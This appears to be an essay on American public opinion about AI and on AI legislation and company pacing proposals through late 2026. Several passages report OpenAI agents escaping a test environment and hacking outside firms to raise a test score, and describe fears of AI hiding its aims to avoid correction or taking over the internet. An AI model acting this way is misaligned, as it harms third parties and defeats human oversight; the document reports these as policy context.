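In 2023 Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. The gap had closed by June 2025 (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*), and a year later Democrats were more worried. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows the same reversal in people's confidence in the government. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives figures for liberals and conservatives.

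| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Which group was more worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2023 to 2026 | 59% to 49% | 46% to 56% | Republicans by 13 points, then Democrats by 7 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, 2024 to 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% | Republicans by 16, then Democrats by 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly, 2024 to 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% | Republicans by 1, then Democrats by 12 |
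| Concerned that AI could end humanity, 2023 to 2026 | 45% to 44% (conservatives) | 42% to 61% (liberals) | Conservatives by 3, then liberals by 17 |

On the first question, the two parties each moved ten points in opposite directions, so the national figure was 52% in both years. The gap between them is smaller than it was in 2023. If the parties kept moving at the same speed, it would reach about 27 points by 2029, roughly equal to the largest gap on nuclear power and less than half the gap on wind.

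The change of president probably explains some of this shift. Joe Biden was in office in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and supporters of each party lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI when the other party was in power. Their answers seem to reflect their views of the president more than their views of AI. Party loyalty cannot explain all of the shift, however, because the share of concerned Democrats had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president.

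The gap between the parties may have widened during 2026. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, the figures were 76% and 54%. Between the two polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump argued against one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. His position may have influenced Republicans. But the polls used different samples, and only the same pollster repeating the same question could confirm the change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September.

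Even where these gaps on the pace of AI are widest, most of one party and an overwhelming majority of the other think it is too fast. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagree more about protecting the environment and competing with other countries, but they were already far apart on those subjects before AI became an issue.

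### One peak or two?

A gap between party averages does not show how opinion is spread within each party. That requires the results for every answer, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania published for a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026 about whether AI's effects would be positive or negative.

| Group | Very positive | Somewhat positive | Equally positive and negative | Somewhat negative | Very negative | Not sure |
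|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5% | 9% | 32% | 21% | 24% | 10% |
| Independents | 10% | 9% | 29% | 14% | 27% | 11% |
| Republicans | 7% | 13% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 7% | 3% | 30% | 22% | 31% | 8% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6% | 14% | 35% | 18% | 14% | 13% |

The middle answer was the most common among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers overall. Only about 8% of Democrats would have to change theirs for the two parties' results to match.

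Independents and people under 30 do show two peaks, one in the middle and one at "very negative". The sample included only 162 independents and 222 people under 30, so the exact distribution of views in each group is uncertain. But neither group has a large cluster at the positive end. If a split is forming, it is between people who think AI is a mixed blessing and people who think it is bad, unlike the dispute between Andreessen and the supporters of a ban. Enthusiasts are rare in the general population. In an Ipsos survey that Roser cites, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

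Age divided people more than party did. Among those under 30, 53% expected AI to be negative overall, compared with 32% of those over 65, a gap three times as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans. McClain and Park (2026) found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young people's concern was still rising, with jobs a growing part of it. However, YouGov found that adults under 45 were somewhat more likely than older people to call the pace about right.

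People who choose the middle answer do not necessarily support a moderate course. They may have no strong view of AI, or they may think it will be wonderful for medicine and terrible for work. Questions about policy are more informative, and they show that the public leans towards restraint. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

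Some pollsters make people choose between two sides. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation. Neither survey offered an option that exactly matched support for moderate rules, so these figures cannot show how many people want something in between.

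Many people support several positions on AI at once. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least a third of adults must have supported both. Many respondents probably saw both as calls for caution, although campaigners treat them as rival programmes.

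### Choosing between hypothetical rules

It is easy to support safety in a survey where it costs nothing. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people give something up. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each. After reading about the benefits and risks of AI in workplaces, policing or warfare, participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating it. Each proposal combined three features:

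- *Aim*: promote innovation or protect safety.
- *Authority*: governments make the rules, or technology companies regulate themselves.
- *Level*: each country acts alone, or countries act together.

Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could measure how much each one changed people's choices. The proposal's aim mattered most, with participants choosing safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first ones 44%, a difference of about 12 percentage points. Government authority and international rules each had an advantage of only about three points. Some pairs had the same aim on both sides, which reduces the measured difference, so participants choosing directly between safety and innovation probably chose safety about six times in ten.

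The preference for safety was clear but not overwhelming. Participants rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so someone who preferred safety did not usually reject a proposal that put innovation first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to rule out chance.

Where people placed themselves on the left-right scale made no difference to their support for regulating AI or to the kind of rules they preferred. Their views depended on whether they thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. This is some of the best evidence against issue polarisation, though it has limits. "Left" and "right" mean different things in China and the United States, so combining results from seven countries could hide a split in one of them. The proposals also did not name a party, and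 voters who like a rule in the abstract may turn against it once a politician they dislike supports it.

A German study found a larger role for politics. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the federal government had commissioned in June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each answer to the other answers that directly help to predict it. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people planned to vote for the left or the right, and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI law was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

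The second link is nearly circular, because someone who calls a law too strict has already partly said whether there should be one. The first is more interesting, but the researchers built their model to exclude any effect of views on AI on how people vote, so they partly assumed the direction of the link. They also asked people about rules in general and a real law in the news, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's participants judged invented rules. Both findings could be right if people divide by party mainly when a rule has a political history.

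### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that warnings of extinction don't displace concern about AI's present harms, so the people who give these two kinds of warning need not be opponents. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Concern about present problems remained high even among those who read the catastrophic headlines.

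Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but they still worried more about immediate harms, whatever they read. This suggests that the dispute between the two groups of critics does not reflect a division in the public.

In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten people wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, so well over half of adults must have wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said of its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans had significant concerns about AI threatening humanity but were much more worried about people using it to harm others. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

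### The public and the people who speak for it

The American government's approach to AI differs more from public opinion than Republican and Democratic voters differ from each other. Lundgren and Tallberg compared the major powers' policies with what their participants wanted and found that American policy, which emphasises innovation and the market, was the worst match, even for American participants. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Democrats benefited little from this, with 23% trusting them more on AI, 21% trusting the Republicans more and 39% trusting neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI.

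Voters who favour caution disagree about who should exercise it. Fox News found them split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% preferring the president. This disagreement could block a moderate law even if nearly everyone wanted one, because any law would have to assign responsibility to someone.

Evidence about elites is thinner. Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-educated, well-paid people in professional or managerial jobs also favoured safety, though less strongly than others did. But these are not the people who run AI companies or sit in parliaments. A proper comparison would ask legislators, executives, campaigners and the public the same questions. For now, the evidence that elites are divided comes mostly from what they say in public, where the incentives to exaggerate are strongest. Even in public, the heads of leading AI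 companies have sided with the worried majority on slowing down, against a president who usually supports their industry.

Zhang and colleagues found the hostility concentrated in online communities devoted to arguing about AI, whose members chose to be there. A person who learned about public opinion from those communities would probably conclude that the country was bitterly divided over AI. Brady, Luo and colleagues showed that people make this kind of mistake about politics in general. It is not yet known whether they make it about AI, because pollsters have mostly asked people for their own views and not for their guesses about other people's. Pollsters could test this by asking Democrats what share of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, then comparing their guesses with the 54% of Republicans who said so in September.

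Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that American citizens lean towards slower AI development and more rules, and that few hold the accelerationist position. They are therefore not polarised in the way that the case against moderation requires. The conflict is sharper among activists and politicians, though nobody has measured how far apart they are on policy. Public opinion could change quickly if ordinary voters follow their leaders. Within two years, and with a change of president, Democrats and Republicans swapped their views on whether the government could regulate AI.

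## What has happened to compromise laws and proposals on AI?

Measured laws on AI have been hard to pass, even though most Americans want slower AI development and more rules. Legislators have been trying since 2024. California and New York now have such laws, but they are much weaker than their sponsors first wanted, and Congress has yet to pass one.

### California needed two attempts

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California senate, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million. That probably excluded every model then on sale. The bill would have required developers of covered models to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical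 harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

Wiener kept making concessions. In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request, legislators removed a proposed new regulator, replaced criminal penalties with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had done harm. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's venture capital firm opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules. Other opponents feared that the bill would drive away start-ups and discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to modify.

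Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it targeted the largest models when small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents, that outsiders check the companies' claims, and that employees who report dangers have legal protection.

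Wiener reworked another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
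| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No rule |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No rule |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

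Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so it depends on size even more than SB 1047 did. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, the maximum fine for a first offence would have been about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

New York's law lost some of the same provisions. In June 2025 the state legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. It forbade companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1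 million and $3 million. The law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the state's financial regulator gained a new office to oversee AI developers.

Both states now require companies to tell the public and the authorities more, but neither law forbids them to release a dangerous model. If these compromises erred, it was probably through too little caution, as Bensinger expected, rather than too much, as Bostrom feared.

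### Congress and the state laws

Many companies and Republicans prefer preemption, a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei objected that AI was changing too fast for such a long freeze, which might leave no regulator actively watching it. He asked instead for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

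Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, then agreed on a five-year freeze with exceptions for laws that protect children and performers. Critics called the exceptions too weak, and Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted by 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

That near-unanimous vote overstated support for state regulation. Even Cruz, the freeze's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it, because he had already lost and had little to gain by holding out. Five months later, Republican leaders tried to put a similar block into the annual defence bill and failed again. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, as saying that both sides were "kind of dug in", and describes a $150 million lobbying war over the question.

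On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has made this argument against every federal attempt since. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's law. The order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and in 2026 Illinois passed a bill on the most advanced models.

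The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year.

House Democrats rejected the bipartisan draft AI bill within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry groups disliked it too. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) nevertheless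 called it the best chance yet of significant federal action.

The draft survived, which suggests that debate does not simply punish qualified positions. Its sponsors spent seven weeks revising the part about advanced models, narrowing the preemption and strengthening the rules on audits and reporting. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June version, endorsed the new one, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI called it the strongest federal safety proposal to date but still asked for changes, according to another statement on the site.

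The result was the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. Representative Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) summarises its terms:

- The largest developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents.
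- Smaller developers would have fewer duties or none, depending on how much they spend on AI research and development.
- A single national standard would replace state rules on transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk.

Under the bill text published by Representative Trahan's office (2026), a developer's spending total includes security and evaluation as well as training. Incident reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

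Two days before the bill appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. One of the bill's Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as a reason to pass it. A Democratic sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, went further and asked for new rules on containing AI systems and a committee vote in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

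The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The delay is partly because each side can tolerate having no deal. People who want strict rules already have laws in California and New York, and would give up part of them by accepting a national standard. People who want light rules can hope that Trump's lawyers will win in court, or that a later bill will override more state law. Both sides have to prefer a compromise to waiting, and they may not, even if nearly everyone involved agrees on audits. This kind of deadlock can happen without much polarisation over AI itself.

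### Money, elections and data centres

The largest political committee on the accelerationist side, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Much of it came from Andreessen's firm and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's campaigning arm in February 2026.

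Neither side mainly campaigns for an extreme. Leading the Future says it wants one national set of rules instead of fifty, and Public First says it wants stronger protections. Yet the first person Leading the Future chose to oppose was Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The act would have affected only a few very large companies and banned nothing they were then selling. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that proposing moderate rules might bring them a well-funded opponent.

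Such a threat can work even if voters never hear an argument about AI. The advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at the software company Palantir because immigration officers use its products. A committee's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. If a committee backs 20 candidates, 18 of whom would have won anyway, and its money changes one result, it can claim 19 wins out of 20, or 95%, even though it affected only one race. Its win rate would also leave out any legislator whom the threat deterred from writing a bill.

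In the November 2026 midterm elections Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, note that more than half of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This seems to conflict with the survey in which only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. But the exit polls let voters call any number of things a major factor, and they combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of household electricity bills.

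The new majority's leaders have started competing over AI. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for independent evaluation of AI models, clear rules to hold companies accountable, and a special committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Van Hollen replied by proposing compulsory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint House and Senate committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

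So the same senator's letter now includes both a proposal to prohibit one line of research and ordinary requests for outside testing. This could mean that opinion is moving towards bans, or equally that a narrow prohibition has become part of a moderate programme, much as the rules agreed at Asilomar included a ban on a few dangerous experiments.

Local votes on data centres were much more one-sided. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that they sided against data centres in nearly every one. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B. In Congress, support for a halt to building data centres was "going mainstream" among Democrats by July, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*.

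These votes are the closest the American public has come to telling the AI industry to stop. But opponents mostly complained about utility bills, water and air pollution, and someone can vote against a noisy building near home without having a view on superintelligence. A local restriction also doesn't regulate how companies test a model, and companies can often build elsewhere. Robert Miles roughly predicted this when he wrote that society would overreact and underreact at the same time.

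### Companies ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the escape, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and other senior executives (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). A day later there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

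The letter was a request for the ability to slow down, and people could sign it without agreeing on when to use that ability. OpenAI itself supported the idea, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that acceleration might become so high "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. A vague request is easier to agree on, but people disagree again as soon as somebody proposes a number.

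Companies want the government involved because a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the escape had forced the company to pause its own training and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd" to anyone who had grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

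Amodei turned the general request into a plan. In June he had already called for compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described his company's approach as "a middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast, and proposed three steps:

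1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and check that everyone complies.

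He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI, so progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's escaped ones but were more capable could take over much of the internet.

Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying their dangers then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of the 2023 letter might reply that governments need years to build institutions, and that a pause in 2023 would have given them a start.

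On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader powers to pace development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose great benefits. The speed limit is the newest part. According to Parekh (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait.

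To estimate how much such a wait would slow development, suppose a new model doubles the speed of research and a company using it would need 90 days to build the next one. During the wait, researchers can keep working with the older model at half that speed.

| Required wait | Days until the next model | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0% |
| 14 days | 97 | 8% |
| 60 days | 120 | 33% |
| 90 days | 135 | 50% |

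A wait of *w* days adds *w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days of delay, where *k* is how many times faster the new model makes research. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait adds about 5 days. If it makes research ten times faster, the same wait adds 54. The rule's effect therefore grows with AI's contribution to research, as one would want from a proportionate limit. However, the rule would never stop progress, and the length of the delay doesn't depend on whether the new model is safe.

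### The attacks on pacing

Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay, even though both run companies that compete with Amodei's. On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with six technology companies. It provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

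Trump rejected calls to work with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But Amodei's second essay praises the White House for starting a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the two governments did agree on a narrower measure.

The loudest critic has been David Sacks, an investor who used to run AI policy in Trump's White House. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei answered that libertarians in Silicon Valley assume all regulation slows technology and helps big companies, while many people elsewhere assume it restrains companies and helps everyone else. He thought both views were too simple, because the effect depends on the specific rules (Fortune, 2026). In early December Axios reported that Sacks had dismissed the November plan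 as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

That charge is plausible in general. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. But a law that covers only the biggest spenders, as the FRONTIER Act would, puts its direct costs on the companies accused of wanting it. The charge is stronger against a rule that every developer must satisfy before releasing a model. It is also stronger against powers that let leading companies agree on how fast to develop AI, since an agreement to slow down could also be an agreement not to compete.

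In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not want the industry to regulate itself. Although Karpf wanted more rules and Sacks wanted fewer, both distrusted Amodei's motives. Any moderate proposal from a company leader is open to the same distrust, whatever it contains.

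Campaigners for stronger limits share Karpf's suspicion. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, had argued in June that "regulation should never come from industry", just as players in a sport should not also be its referees (Axios, *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). Unlike Sacks, he wanted the government to take the authority that companies were offering to share.

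### A much longer slowdown

The case for more time than Amodei proposed comes in its most detailed form from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit organisation whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its new proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a longer account, based on an interview with one of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. He described four principles:

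- *Buy time.* The United States and China agree not to let AI improve itself at runaway speed. Development goes on and then pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts.
- *Publish the research.* Companies disclose almost everything about how they train models, so that outsiders can check for unsafe practices and hidden aims.
- *Spread the technology.* Other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly on it.
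- *Keep it reversible.* If the deal collapses, its members destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise a renewed race would start with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, and would go faster than the race that the deal had stopped.

Each government would regulate its own companies and check the others. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. They expect the monitoring equipment to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

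Kokotajlo thinks a few extra months would not be enough. A capable AI with the wrong aims might realise that researchers would correct it, and hide those aims until it was too late to correct them. Developers could not then rely on finding and fixing each fault before the next model. This is also the most serious objection to Amodei's plan, since an evaluator inside the company can't report a fault that nobody can detect. Amodei would answer that the extra time is meant for finding better ways to look inside models.

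Plan A is hard to place between building AI and banning it. It would still allow enormous change, and in its scenario the economy eventually doubles about once a year and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. But it also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers never learn to make superintelligence safe, so it could become the lasting prohibition that Bostrom worried about. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. On those figures, the chance that the world both adopts the plan and escapes catastrophe is about 4% to 17%.

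Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend what would work, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. He also supports smaller steps, such as making companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. A company that now used 60% of its computing power for research would have to cut that share by two-thirds, which would probably slow it far more than a 14-day wait. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

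### Did any of this change what companies do?

None of these contests has led to a national ban on advanced AI or left companies free of rules. The states reached compromises, while Congress deadlocked with members of both parties still negotiating. Both sides attacked moderate proposals, as the pessimists expect, but some critics withdrew their objections when they got changes, and Wiener passed a version of his bill a year after a veto. In practice, deadlock favours the accelerationists, with whom few voters agree, because companies keep building while Congress waits.

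The state laws have probably changed companies' conduct only a little. As Amodei noted in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing safety policies when no federal law required them to. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made such policies compulsory and enforceable in California. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own policy had promised. OpenAI denied this and said the policy's wording was ambiguous. Before 2026 the group could have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise at most. Even so, a company that only just meets the law's revenue threshold of $500 million would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for each violation.

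Federal officials had more immediate influence without any new law. By June 2026 Trump's allies in the technology industry were quarrelling over restrictions on access to the most advanced American models, and Sacks warned that the restrictions could make the country lose its lead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Decisions about powerful models were made through improvised channels. When Amazon had concerns about one, it took them to the Treasury secretary, who already knew about the model because large banks planned to use it. This gave the government some control, but companies could not know in advance what would trigger a restriction, and the next administration need not keep these arrangements.

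The clearest changes came from the companies, mostly after the OpenAI escape. OpenAI interrupted its training. Anthropic let outside evaluators in and, Parekh reports, delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait, although other news may have contributed. That wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, and for now his company can end it whenever it likes.

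## Do uncompromising campaigners help or hurt moderates?

Connor Leahy of ControlAI wants far stricter limits on AI than Amodei does. His demands may make Amodei's plan look reasonable by comparison, or they may persuade people that everyone who worries about AI is a fanatic. Sociologists call either result the radical flank effect, meaning the help or harm a movement's extreme wing does to its moderate wing. McCormick assumed the effect would be helpful when he compared extreme positions to pulls on a rope.

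### Who paid for the civil rights movement?

The first systematic evidence came from the American civil rights movement. Haines's *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* argued that militant groups had helped the moderates instead of provoking a white backlash against them. He mainly measured money from outside donors, such as churches, unions, foundations and companies. He ranked seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, and followed their income from 1952 to 1970. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, while that of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the militants had made donors more eager to fund a moderate alternative.

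Haines's data were poor. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) noted that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. The seven groups did not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal is central to the argument. Haines also credited militants with helping bring about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, because officials preferred the moderates' old demands to the radical ones. But the Panthers formed in 1966, so they can't have influenced either law.

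Cause and effect may also run the other way. A small group might turn to drastic tactics because the moderates are already getting the attention and money, and the accounts would look much the same as if those tactics had helped the moderates.

### Drastic tactics helped the moderates slightly

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments that avoided that problem. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on farms, others that it wanted to end all use of animals for food. In some versions its members held peaceful marches, and in others they blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

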